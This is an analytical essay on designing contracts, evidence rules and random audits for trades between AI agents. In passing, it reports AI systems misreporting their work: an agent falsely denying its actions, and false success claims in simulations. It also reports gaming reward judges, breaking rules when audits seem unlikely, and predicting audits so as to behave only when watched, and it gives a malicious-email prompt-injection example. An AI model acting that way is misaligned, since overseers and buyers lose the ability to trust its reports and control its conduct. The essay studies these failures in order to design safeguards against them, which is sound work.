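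Part of this accuracy comes from knowing what contracts usually contain. In the larger set, the models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual default and 60% when it departed from it. The parties had also agreed on every hidden clause, whereas a real contract may have a gap because the parties never agreed on that point. Arbel and Hoffman add that their argument rests on contracts written by people, where the rest of the text reflects a human bargain. It might not hold for contracts that AI agents draft.

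Using several models helps less than it seems to. In the set of 119 contracts, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.54. If two models are each wrong 13% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1.7% of cases. With a correlation of 0.54, the figure is

*0.13² + 0.54 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.078*,

or about 8%. When the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong about 60% of the time.

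Asking one model repeatedly is no better as a test of clarity, because the model can make the same judgment call every time. Rhodes had a model repeat five times the task of extracting the facts needed to check each requirement. Its consistency didn't distinguish the checkable requirements from those that needed judgment, although only 20 requirements reached this test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model meets a word with several legitimate readings and returns just one. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but the same problem could arise in a contract. If the interpreter reports only that two Smith records should remain, neither agent learns that the buyer's reading was equally good. The agents can ask the interpreter to list the plausible readings before it chooses one.

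If the supplier and the interpreter run on the same model, the supplier can simulate a dispute before doing the work, trying shortcuts until it finds one that the interpreter would accept. The two may also share mistakes that a different model would catch. The nearest evidence is another test by Rhodes, who compared the verdicts of programs written to check requirements with those of a reference model. A program's agreement with the model did not indicate whether the requirement was checkable. Likewise, if the supplier and the interpreter share a model, the supplier's reading could match the ruling without showing that the requirement is checkable.

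Predicting how a contract will be read can also help, if both parties can do it. Arbel and Hoffman propose "choice of model" clauses, which name the model and procedure for filling gaps. Both parties could then run the draft through the model before signing and change any clause whose predicted reading they dislike. If only the supplier has access to the model, only the supplier knows where the gaps are.

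### A drafting procedure

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports early success with rewriting rules repeatedly until interpreters apply them more consistently. Two trading agents could adapt the idea as follows:

1. Define the terms that affect payment, and note who writes each record that a check would rely on.
2. Have each agent write test cases from its own side. Both agents answer all the cases separately, then negotiate wherever their answers differ.
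3. Give the clause and the cases, without the agreed answers, to models from several developers, and vary the wording of the questions. Ask one more model to look for the cheapest way to comply in name only. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a similar search of real regulations, which compares a model's exploits with loopholes that regulators later closed.
4. Rewrite the clause wherever the verdicts split, and also wherever the models agree on an answer that the two agents rejected.
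5. Attach the agreed cases to the contract and name an interpreter for the rest, including its version, its prompt and what happens if it gives no clear answer.

For the clause "Fill in missing addresses with reasonable care", the agents might collect ten verdicts on each of five cases. The results below are invented.

| What the supplier did | Complied or breached, old clause | Complied or breached, new clause |
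|---|---|---|
| Copied the address from last month's order | 10–0 | 10–0 |
| Copied the address from a three-year-old order | 7–3 | 0–10 |
| Guessed the town from the telephone area code | 5–5 | 0–10 |
| Found no order and left the field blank | 8–2 | 10–0 |
| Copied the address from an order sent as a gift | 6–4 | 6–4 |

By Dong and colleagues' formula, the old clause scores 0.69. The agents agree that old addresses and guesses are worse than blanks, and they rewrite the clause:

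*"The supplier fills in a missing address only by copying the delivery address from the customer's latest order in the buyer's order history, and records the order number. If there is no order from the past two years, it leaves the address blank and marks it 'not found'. The attached cases form part of this clause. If the text and cases do not settle a dispute, the named model decides, using the attached prompt in three agreed wordings. If its three verdicts differ, the supplier owes no penalty."*

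The new clause scores 0.19, and all the remaining disagreement comes from the gift order. The agents could add a sentence about gifts, but if such orders are rare, leaving them to the interpreter probably takes less work. The order number lets an adjudicator compare each address with the buyer's records instead of trusting the supplier's claim that it was careful.

The new clause forbids the supplier to use other sources, even though a careful supplier might have found some of the blank addresses there. If those addresses are worth enough to the buyer, it could allow other sources and accept more disputes.

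## Collecting evidence that a third party can use

The order numbers in the redrafted address clause help an adjudicator only if somebody hands over the buyer's unedited order history. Most contract models skip this step. They start from a list of verifiable facts, whereas a real court acts on the evidence the parties choose to present, as Bull and Watson pointed out in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (2004).

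In Bull and Watson's model, evidence consists of documents, and what happened determines which documents exist. For example, a debtor who claims to have repaid a loan has a cancelled cheque only if the payment went through, but can find a friend to testify either way. The cheque is hard evidence, while the friend's testimony is what Bull and Watson call a "cheap document", one that is available whatever happened. A cheap document can't help a court determine what happened, because a party that gains by presenting it will do so whether or not its claim is true.

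A third party can verify a fact that both agents observed if the fact left a record that would not exist if the fact were false, and if whoever holds the record gains by showing it.

### Six kinds of evidence

The data-cleaning buyer could ask for any of the following.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Who could alter or omit it | Cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own report | That the supplier made the claim | The supplier | Almost nothing | Very little |
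| The buyer's records, such as past orders | What the buyer had on file | The buyer | Low if the buyer keeps them anyway | Customers' details |
| A shared log that nobody can edit | Which files and messages passed between the two, and when | Either side, by acting outside the log | Set-up and storage | Everything in the log, to the other side |
| An outside service's records | That a payment or look-up took place | The service, perhaps in league with one side | Usually a fee | The transaction, to the service |
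| A test of the output | Quality, on the points tested | The supplier, by tuning the work to the test; the buyer, by swapping the file | Low for a program, more for a reviewer | The output, to the tester |
| Re-running the work | What the stated method produces | The supplier, by naming a method it didn't use | About as much as the job | The raw data and the supplier's method |

Self-reports need other evidence to support them. For example, OpenAI's October 2026 disclosures, reported by ABC News, include an agent that falsely denied what it had done. A log that only the supplier writes is no better than a self-report, since a careless supplier can write the same entries as a careful one.

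The supplier can make its log slightly better evidence by sending the buyer a cryptographic hash of it each day. The hash is a short string, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file. It tells the buyer practically nothing about the supplier's methods, and in a dispute the adjudicator can read the log in private and check that it still matches the hash. But the supplier could have written a false log to begin with. The postal register's record of 400 look-ups is much harder to fake, though it doesn't show that the supplier used the answers.

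Re-running the work is often inconclusive when a language model did the job. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) explains that hosted models can give different outputs for the same input, even with their randomness turned off, because rounding varies with how servers batch requests and because providers update models without notice. A different result therefore doesn't prove that the supplier lied. Re-running is also expensive, so a buyer would probably do it only for a sample of the batches of work.

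Testing the output has its own errors, and Kadaboina measured some of them in a small pilot. AI reviewers looked at 100 programming problems, each with a standard solution and a deliberately broken one. Three Anthropic models voting by majority caught 98% of the broken programs but also flagged 27% of the standard ones. The false alarm rate was 5% on one set of problems and 42% on the other, partly because some of the standard solutions had real bugs that the test suite had missed. When all three reviewers had to agree, detection fell to 88% and false alarms to 10%. That is a slightly better basis for a penalty, because the gap between the two rates grows from 71 to 78 points. (Kadaboina chose the reviewers' prompts using some of the same problems, so the false alarm rates are probably too low.)

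### When silence counts as evidence

In the right conditions, a party can't hide a damaging record by keeping quiet about it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box. The seller may say as little as it likes but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

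Similarly, suppose the postal register gives the supplier a signed statement of how many records it looked up. A supplier that looked up every record will show the statement. A supplier that looked up all but one will then show its statement too, because if it stayed silent it could be mistaken for one that looked up fewer. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, so the adjudicator can treat a silent supplier as one that looked up nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this strategy extreme scepticism, and the supplier's best response to it is full disclosure. The argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the adjudicator can detect when something has been withheld.

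The second condition is the difficult one. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that the argument fails when nobody knows how much evidence a party has and the party can't prove that it has none. For example, a supplier may have no statement because the register's system was down that day.

Suppose 80% of suppliers work carefully, a careful one ends up with a statement with probability *h*, and a careless one has nothing to show. If a supplier stays silent, the probability that it was careful is

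*0.8(1 − h) / (0.8(1 − h) + 0.2)*.

The probability that a silent supplier is careful is zero if the statement always exists, 29% if it exists nine times in ten, and 67% if it exists half the time.

Penalising silence can still be useful. With *h* = 0.9, a rule that does so catches every careless supplier but also penalises one careful supplier in ten. Care costs 10, so by the earlier formula the penalty must be at least 10/(1 − 0.1) = 11.1, compared with 25 for the acceptance test. The rule also gives careful suppliers a reason to obtain their statements, but it depends on careless suppliers being unable to forge one.

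### Who should have to produce the record

If the only hard evidence is a trace in the supplier's files showing that it ran a quick script, the supplier will never hand it over, and the buyer can't use it. A record that exists only when the work was careful would help, because the supplier would gladly show it. Bull and Watson prove that a contract between two parties can pay the supplier more for careful work than for careless work only if the supplier holds a document that exists when the work was careful but not when it was careless, or the buyer holds one that exists when the work was careless but not when it was careful.

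An adjudicator may not be able to get the trace by ordering the supplier to hand it over. Bull and Watson doubt that such orders can work in general, because a court that doesn't know what happened can't tell a hidden document from one that never existed. If both sides have a copy of every record, this problem disappears, since whichever side benefits from a record will produce it. This is a good argument for a shared log, if the parties can accept how much it exposes.

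If only one side holds the record, the contract should put the burden of proof on that side, so it loses the point unless it produces evidence. This rule suits records that show compliance and that the holder can't forge. In the data-cleaning contract, it might read: "If a batch fails the test, the supplier repays the fee unless it produces the postal register's signed statement of its look-ups."

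The words "if a batch fails the test" matter because producing evidence has a cost. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden as a way to keep that cost down. In their model both sides can get the evidence and know what it shows, so the side with the burden produces it only when it helps, and the other side never needs to. The burden should fall on the buyer if

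*P(breach) × buyer's cost < P(no breach) × supplier's cost*,

and otherwise on the supplier. Suppose proof costs the buyer 10 and the supplier 4, and again 80% of suppliers are careful. After a failed test, the chance that the supplier was careless is 0.10/0.18, or 56%. Putting the burden on the buyer then costs 5.6 on average, against 1.8 for the supplier. After a pass, the chance of carelessness is only 12%, and the figures are 1.2 and 3.5. So the supplier should have to prove its care after a failure, and the buyer should have to prove carelessness after a pass. If the buyer has no way to get the evidence at all, its cost is in effect unlimited and the supplier should bear the burden in both cases.

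### Records that come with a check

An adjudicator who receives a supplier's records still has to work out how to check them. Kadaboina proposes that agents attach a standard record to each important claim, giving its source and the way to check it. There are four kinds of claim, illustrated here with the data-cleaning job:

- *Measurement:* "The register lists 9,412 matching addresses." The checker fetches the register's record and compares the number.
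- *Citation:* "This address comes from order 4417." The checker fetches the order and looks for the quoted text.
- *Inference:* "The customer has no order from the past two years, so the field stays blank." The checker applies the stated rule to the stated facts.
- *Analogy:* "These two records resemble a known pair of duplicates." The checker computes the similarity again.

Each check ends in "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". The first two kinds of check give the same verdict every time, but the other two do so only if a fixed program runs them. If a language model runs them, an auditor can see the model's input and rerun the check, but the new verdict may differ from the old one. The analogy check also has a loophole, because if the agent doesn't state a similarity score, the claim passes whenever the checker can compute one, however low.

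A record also includes a hash of the source, so an auditor can tell if someone changed the source later. This doesn't stop a supplier from citing an order it invented in a database it controls. Kadaboina used a program to check all 38,563 reachable states in models of the system and found no violation of the protocol's rules, such as the rule that a user never sees a suppressed claim. But this only tests how the system handles claims, and the system would still accept a false claim with a matching false source. For the address clause, the order history should therefore come from the buyer or, better, from a copy that both sides hashed before the work began.

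### Machine-checkable terms that agents still break

Compliance with some terms is unambiguous. For example, a download link may work only for ten minutes and only if the agent passes it on character for character. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 model variants on 33 tasks with rules of this kind. The rules came from the services that the agents used, not from deals between agents, and the models had no reason to cheat. A program graded every attempt from the server's log of requests and ignored the agent's own account.

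Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 77.8%. GPT-5.2 scored 74.8% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 7.1%, while several small or less trained models scored zero. Stronger models have come out since, but newer models didn't always do better on this test. GPT-5 scored 70.7% and its successor GPT-5.1 scored 48.5%, mostly because GPT-5.1 altered text that it should have copied exactly. Every task had a working reference solution, so the terms could be kept.

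When a term is perfectly verifiable, an adjudicator can establish a breach, and the threat of a penalty can deter an agent that would otherwise choose to break the term. A penalty does much less when the agent is unable to comply. Copying errors can also spoil the evidence. If an agent tidies the formatting of a signed receipt, the signature no longer matches, and the adjudicator can't tell the damaged receipt from a forged one. It is safer for the service to send receipts straight to a shared log than to pass them through the agent.

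### Blocking a breach in advance

Evidence would matter less if the agent couldn't break the contract. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running the agent inside a closed environment, the Airlock, which controls all of its tools. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof is wrong. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but checking it is easy.

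In symbols, let *C(s)* mean that state *s* complies with the contract, and let *D(i, s, s′)* mean that a call with input *i*, made in state *s*, could lead to state *s′*. The agent sees only part of the state, *View(s) = v*. It has to prove that the tool's model covers the call, and that

*C(s′) holds whenever View(s) = v, C(s) and D(i, s, s′)*.

The call must therefore be safe in every compliant state that fits what the agent can see.

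In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated 7 or higher. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the proof fails. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5, because the Airlock records the first rating and reuses it for the same hotel and evidence. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent proves that the nights are booked and the visa granted, the Airlock releases a fee of 300 euros without asking the family. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

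The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, but it needs seven assumptions:

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The models of the tools cover everything that can happen during a call, including changes from outside.
3. The contract starts in a compliant state, and the Airlock's own actions between calls keep it there.
4. The Airlock runs as specified.
5. Its records describe the world correctly.
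6. The clauses, if kept, give the parties the protection they want.
7. The agent can't act except through the Airlock.

If the first four assumptions hold, the recorded state complies with the contract. The fifth and sixth extend this to the real world, which the records may not match. For example, they might show 1,900 euros committed when the hotel has added a fee. The seventh lets the parties make the other assumptions without studying the particular agent.

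Some terms can't be checked with a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties appoint an expert when they sign, for example a particular model with a fixed prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth. The Airlock enforces that verdict even if it is wrong.

For the data-cleaning contract, the Airlock could require a proof that each new address matches the customer's latest order, which would keep guesses out of the file. "Reasonable care" would still need an expert to judge it. The Airlock can block forbidden actions, but it can't make the supplier do the work. A supplier that does nothing until the deadline breaks none of these clauses, and the buyer gets its money back but still has an uncleaned file.

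## Setting how often to audit and how much to penalise

Some evidence is expensive to examine. The data-cleaning supplier's trace may show that it ran a quick script, but somebody has to read the trace, and re-running the work costs about as much as the job itself. An audit is a costly check that reveals, with some error, what a party did or what state it was in. The buyer has to decide how often to pay for an audit and how much the supplier should owe when one indicates a breach.

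### Auditing only when the news is bad

Economists first studied this problem in lending, under the name costly state verification. One party reports a fact, and the other can check the report only at a cost. The classic papers are Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) and Douglas Gale and Martin Hellwig's *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (1985).

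Suppose a lender agent advances the supplier the 30 it needs to rent computing time, which it will use to clean a dataset and sell it to other customers. The revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the supplier sees it. The lender can pay 5 to audit the supplier's accounts and learn the exact revenue. The supplier can repay only out of this revenue, and both sides care only about what they earn on average.

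Assume for now that the lender either always audits a given report or never does. All the reports it never audits must then require the same payment, because the supplier would otherwise always make the one with the lowest payment. The lender audits any supplier that reports revenue below this fixed payment, and takes all the revenue it finds. Taking all of it lets the lender set a lower fixed payment, so fewer reports fall short of it.

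If the fixed payment is *D*, the lender receives *D* with probability 1 − *D*/100. Otherwise it collects *D*/2 on average and pays 5 for the audit. It gets its 30 back if

*D(1 − D/100) + (D/100)(D/2 − 5) = 30*,

which gives *D* = 40. The lender audits 40% of the time, at an average cost of 2.

This contract is an ordinary debt, with an audit taking the place of bankruptcy. Other contracts need more audits. If the lender left the supplier half its revenue after an audit, the fixed payment would have to rise to 60, and the lender would audit 60% of the time. If the lender took a percentage of revenue instead of a fixed payment, it would have to audit every report and take 70% of the revenue to recover the advance and the cost of the audits.

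Contracts that allow excuses can work the same way. The supplier owes a finished batch unless it reports an excuse, such as the postal register being down, and the buyer checks only the excuses.

### Why random audits are cheaper

The lender has to audit every low report. A supplier with a revenue of exactly 40 keeps nothing if it's honest, so it has nothing to lose by lying and will lie unless it is certain to be audited.

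Suppose that a supplier caught lying pays the 40 it owed and also loses future business worth 40. Reporting zero saves it 40 if no audit follows and costs it an extra 40 if one does, so the lender needs to audit only half of these reports. Reporting 20 saves only 20, so auditing one in three of those reports is enough. Averaged over all revenues, the lender audits about 12% of the time instead of 40%, and the average cost of auditing falls from 2 to about 0.6. The lender can pass on some of this saving through a lower fixed payment.

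Townsend had noticed that random audits could do better than audits that were certain to happen. In *Samurai Accountant* (1987), Kim Border and Joel Sobel worked out the best random schemes for auditing a party that reports its own wealth. As the reported wealth rises, the payment rises and the chance of an audit falls. If an audit confirms the report, the party gets some of its payment back, which gives it a reason to welcome audits when it is honest and a further reason not to lie. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), also favour random audits and rewards for honesty when the reporting party dislikes risk. So the simple debt contract is generally not the best one if the lender can commit to auditing at random.

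### How much auditing deters a breach

The same reasoning applies to the supplier's hidden choice between careful and careless work. In the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma, the monitor checked every move, and the gap between its detection rate *q* and false alarm rate *p*, times the penalty *t*, had to be at least the gain *g* from defecting. If the buyer audits only a share *a* of jobs, the expected penalty shrinks in proportion, and the deterrence condition becomes

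*a × (q − p) × t ≥ g*.

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 100, a detection rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, the buyer has to audit 10/((0.8 − 0.05) × 100) = 13.3% of jobs.

The table shows how this rate changes with the penalty if each audit costs 2.

| Penalty | Lowest audit rate that deters | Audit cost per job | Careful jobs penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | None is enough | – | – |
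| 20 | 66.7% | 1.33 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0.27 | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.03 | 0.07% |

If limited liability caps the penalty at 12, even auditing every job costs a careless supplier on average only 0.75 × 12 = 9 more than a careful one, which is less than the 10 it saves by being careless. The buyer then needs an audit with a gap of at least 10/12, or about 0.83. Alternatively, it can pay the supplier more than the work costs and withhold the money after a bad audit, so that the supplier has more to lose.

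With a larger penalty, fewer audits are needed, which is why Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) points towards severe and rare punishment. A careful supplier is no worse off on average, since it expects to lose 0.67 per job to false alarms in every row where the audits deter. But with a penalty of 1,000, it loses the full 1,000 on one job in 1,500, and a small supplier might not survive that.

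The buyer can also save on audits by auditing only batches that fail the acceptance test. Careful batches fail 10% of the time and careless ones 50%. If the audit's errors are independent of the test's, auditing every failed batch would penalise 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of careless batches and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of careful ones. With a penalty of 100, the buyer can deter carelessness by auditing about a quarter of failed batches. When the supplier is careful, that is only 2.5% of all batches instead of 13.3%. However, the penalty now has to be at least 25, up from 13.3, because half the careless batches pass the test and are never audited.

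### How language models respond to audits and penalties

According to the formula, all the audit rates in the table deter equally well. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* while training a language model of about two billion parameters. The model learned from scores given by a second, fallible model, and had found ways to raise its score without writing better answers. Random audits replaced the score with one from two better judges and fined the model if the original score was much higher. The researchers kept the average fine the same while varying how often the model was fined.

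Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. Separate models, acting as judges, compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training. They preferred the new answers 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% when 2% of answers were audited at a fine rate of 50, and 71.4% when 20% were audited at a fine rate of 5. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a few enormous fines dominating each training update. That explanation might apply to a supplier agent that its operator retrains on past earnings, but it wouldn't apply to one that reads the penalty in its contract and works out the odds.

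Mentioning an unlikely audit and a fine in an agent's prompt can reduce its compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as purchasing assistants under a rule to buy only from certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the rule was firmly worded and the prompt didn't mention enforcement, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Five models still complied every time.

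The models that broke the rule acted as the deterrence condition predicts, because even a certain fine of $2,400 would only have cancelled the saving. But the condition doesn't predict that they would comply when nobody mentioned a fine, as they did. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price for lateness. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. Each of these percentages comes from at most 25 trials, so the smaller differences between models mean little, but the drop for Gemini is far too big to be chance.

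If these results carry over to contracts, a buyer that can't impose an adequate penalty may do better to state the duty firmly and leave the penalty out. That works only if the supplier is already inclined to follow rules, and the buyer can't see what instructions the supplier's operator has given it. The audits in this experiment were also only described in a prompt, so no model ever paid a fine or learned that the threat was empty.

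Telling agents about rewards seems to improve the quality of their work even less. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two models on 60 tasks and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, whereas giving the agents more computing resources for hard tasks did have an effect.

### Contracts with inspections

An audit can also make payment for results cheaper. *Contract Design with Safety Inspections* (Alireza Fallah and Michael Jordan, 2024) and *Contracts with Inspections* (Tomer Ezra, Stefano Leonardi and Matteo Russo, 2026) both model a buyer who can pay to learn which action the supplier took. In the second model, the buyer can withhold payment if the supplier didn't take the agreed action.

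Take the bonus contract for the data-cleaning job. Without inspections, the buyer pays 25 for a pass, or 22.5 on average. Suppose it now inspects a share *a* of the passing batches, always finds out whether the supplier was careful, and withholds the bonus *b* if it wasn't. A careless supplier gets the bonus only if the batch passes and escapes inspection, so care is worthwhile when

*0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.5b(1 − a)*, or *b ≥ 10/(0.4 + 0.5a)*.

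If an inspection costs 10, inspecting every passing batch lets the buyer cut the bonus to 11.1. The buyer then spends an average of 10 on bonuses and 9 on inspections, for a total of 19. Inspecting only 61% of passing batches lowers the total further. The bonus is then 14.1, and the buyer spends about 12.7 on bonuses and 5.5 on inspections, which add up to about 18.3 before rounding. The buyer should inspect every passing batch if an inspection costs less than about 6, and none if it costs more than about 31.

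Fallah and Jordan also find that when inspections cost more, the principal carries out fewer of them and pays the agent more. A principal that shares one inspection budget among many agents may ignore those that are expensive to inspect and spend the whole budget on the rest. Ezra and colleagues study inspections that cover several possible actions at once. A computer can find the best random inspection scheme efficiently if each further action is cheaper to check when the principal is already checking others, but not for every pattern of costs.

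Often the buyer can't learn the agent's action at any price and can only evaluate the result more closely. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study a user who gets a cheap first signal of an AI provider's quality, such as a keyword check, and then decides whether to pay for a better evaluation. This is the same idea as auditing only the failed batches. In one of their examples, good work is worth 2 to the user and costs the provider 1, but the cheap signal is uninformative and an inspection costs 1. The user has to pay 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, so the inspection uses up the gain of 1 that the trade would otherwise have created.

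In this model, no contract with random inspections is best, because the buyer can always save money by inspecting less often and paying more when it finds careful work. The data-cleaning buyer could inspect one passing batch in a thousand, pay 11,111 whenever it finds careful work, and pay nothing otherwise. A careful supplier would still earn 10 on average, while the buyer would spend about a hundredth of a unit per job on inspections. Inspecting one batch in a million, with a proportionally larger payment, would be cheaper still. Saig and colleagues show that a best contract does exist under either of two realistic limits. One is that the contract cannot pay more after an inspection than without one, a rule the bonus contract above already follows. The other is that the buyer cannot commit to an inspection rate.

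### An auditor that expects to find nothing

The calculations above mostly assume that the buyer audits as often as it promised. But if the promise makes the supplier careful, each audit costs money and only confirms that care, so the buyer would rather skip it, and the supplier can foresee this.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse the problem as a game between an AI that does the work and an auditor, each acting for its own reward. In the data-cleaning job, suppose that each audit costs 2 and makes no errors, that carelessness again saves the supplier 10, and that a supplier caught being careless pays the buyer a penalty of 100. If the supplier is always careful, the buyer stops auditing. The supplier then becomes careless, so the buyer wants to audit everything, which makes the supplier careful again.

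In equilibrium, both sides act at random. The supplier is willing to mix careful and careless work if the expected penalty equals the 10 it saves by being careless. With a penalty of 100, the buyer must therefore audit 10/100 = 10% of jobs. The buyer is willing to audit only some jobs if the penalty it expects to collect from each audit equals the audit's cost of 2, so the supplier must breach on 2/100 = 2% of jobs.

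Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. If carelessness saved the supplier 20, the buyer would audit twice as often, but the breach rate would stay at 2%. If the cost of an audit fell to 1, breaches would fall to 1%, but the audit rate would stay at 10%. A buyer that received only half of the penalty would tolerate breaches on 4% of jobs, and one that received none of it would never audit.

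The buyer would do better if it could commit in advance to an audit rate. Suppose a pass is worth 100 more to the buyer than a fail. Carelessness lowers the chance of a pass by 40 percentage points, so each breach costs the buyer 40 on average. In the game, penalties cover the cost of the audits on average, but the supplier breaches on 2% of jobs, so the buyer loses 0.8 per job. If the buyer could commit to auditing slightly more than 10% of jobs, the supplier would always be careful, and the buyer would lose only about 0.2 per job, the cost of the audits.

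Agarwal and colleagues get around the problem by changing the rewards while both models are still learning. They trained a pair of AI agents, one that wrote programs and one that checked them, and this reduced false solutions by up to 52%. But a buyer doesn't control the supplier's training, so it has to put the commitment into the contract. A random draw that neither side can steer would do it:

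1. Before the work starts, the buyer picks a long random number and sends the supplier its hash.
2. The supplier delivers the batch together with a hash of its trace and a random number of its own.
3. The buyer reveals its number, and both sides add the two together. If the last four digits of the sum are below 1,334, the job gets an audit, which happens 13.3% of the time.
4. An auditor that the buyer has already paid for the whole series of jobs carries it out. If the buyer refuses to reveal its number, it loses the right to any penalty and still owes the fee.

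The buyer fixed its number before it saw the supplier's, and the supplier chose its own without knowing the buyer's. The draw is therefore fair as long as one of them picked at random. Because the buyer has already paid, it saves nothing by skipping an audit. An adjudicator can later check the numbers against the hash. (The auditor might still take a bribe from the supplier, which no random draw can prevent.)

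### Agents that see an audit coming

The audit rate in the deterrence condition is the chance of an audit that the supplier perceives while it is working. Suppose jobs arrive evenly through the week, and the buyer audits 18% of weekday jobs and 1.7% of weekend jobs. The average is the required 13.3%, but a supplier that notices the pattern will be careless every weekend. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) argue in *Blindfold* that the choice of what to audit has to stay hidden until the agent has acted. Otherwise, audits of a random sample can make a misbehaving agent look honest.

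A capable agent may learn to predict audits from very slight patterns. Su's design for a personal AI agent therefore includes a scheduler that picks the most useful checks its budget allows and assigns them at random. If one check catches a false claim with probability *s₁* and an independent one with probability *s₂*, at least one of them catches it with probability

*1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)*.

Two checks that each catch 60% of false claims together catch 84%. The formula leaves out false alarms, which also rise with a second check. If each check wrongly flags 5% of true claims, the two together wrongly flag almost 10%. The gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate still grows from 55 to 74 percentage points, so the second check may well be worth adding.

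In Su's simulations of 3,000 tasks, 33% of the successes that agents claimed were false when nobody verified them. Checking every task cut this to 15%, but the value created per unit of cost fell from 7.1 to 5.1 because many of the tasks weren't worth checking. The full system, which schedules audits at random, cut false claims to 11.5% and raised the value per unit of cost to 16.7. It also assigned models to tasks and promoted agents that did well, so these gains can't all be attributed to random scheduling. Su holds that predictable audits are no better than none against an agent that games them, but the simulation doesn't test this, since a fixed formula determines how often the simulated agent tries to cheat.

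Auditing only suspicious cases has a similar weakness to auditing on a timetable. In one version of their training experiment, Wang and colleagues audited only answers whose scores from two models differed by more than a set amount. Each audit improved the answers about as much as a random one did, but slightly more answers than expected (an excess of 3.7%) landed just below the threshold. This evidence is weak, because the difference from random audits could be chance. The number of audits was also harder to control. As the model changed, it triggered audits on 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. A buyer that audits failed batches could reduce both problems by also auditing a few passing ones at random.

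The buyer can also disguise the audit as ordinary work. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a principal that hides from an AI whether a task is real or a test. An AI with the wrong goals can't tell when misbehaviour would benefit it, so it either reveals those goals during a test or behaves well in the real task. For data cleaning, the buyer could send old batches whose correct addresses it has since confirmed. These tests are easy to mark, and the results are hard to dispute. But a supplier agent that keeps records of past jobs may recognise a customer file it has seen before and realise it is being tested.

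### When checking costs more than the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of doing many kinds of work with AI falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying that work depends on scarce human time. Firms then find it profitable to use unverified AI output. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect AI checkers to help less than people hope, because they tend to miss the same things as the AI that did the work. This lowers the detection rate in the deterrence condition for exactly the shortcuts a supplier would choose.

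Audits can be worthwhile even when each one is expensive, because the buyer needs to check only some jobs. The bonus contract costs the buyer 22.5 on average, and the alternative is a flat fee of 10 plus random audits. With a penalty of 100, the buyer audits 13.3% of jobs, so the alternative is cheaper if each audit costs less than about 94, more than nine times the cost of care. (The supplier would want a slightly higher fee to cover false alarms, but the buyer gets that back in penalties.) If the penalty can't exceed 20, the buyer has to audit two-thirds of jobs, and the limit falls to about 19. A low cap on penalties therefore raises the buyer's costs much more when audits are expensive.

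Sometimes the buyer has to check every job because the payment depends on the measured quality. In the model by Sreenivas and Larson, a fixed checking cost leaves the best share unchanged and affects only whether the buyer hires anyone. With their two Llama models, the buyer hires if checking costs less than the equivalent of about 45 points of accuracy. Sreenivas and Larson leave random checks for later work. In principle, a buyer could check one job in ten and pay ten times the share on that job, which would give a risk-neutral supplier the same incentive at a tenth of the checking cost. Saig and colleagues found no best contract because their model allows this kind of substitution.

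*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how thoroughly to check the result. A slight improvement in the AI or the worker can abruptly switch the worker from doing the task alone to delegating with checks, or from delegating with checks to delegating without any. Similarly, a buyer's fixed audit rate could stop making sense after the supplier's next upgrade.

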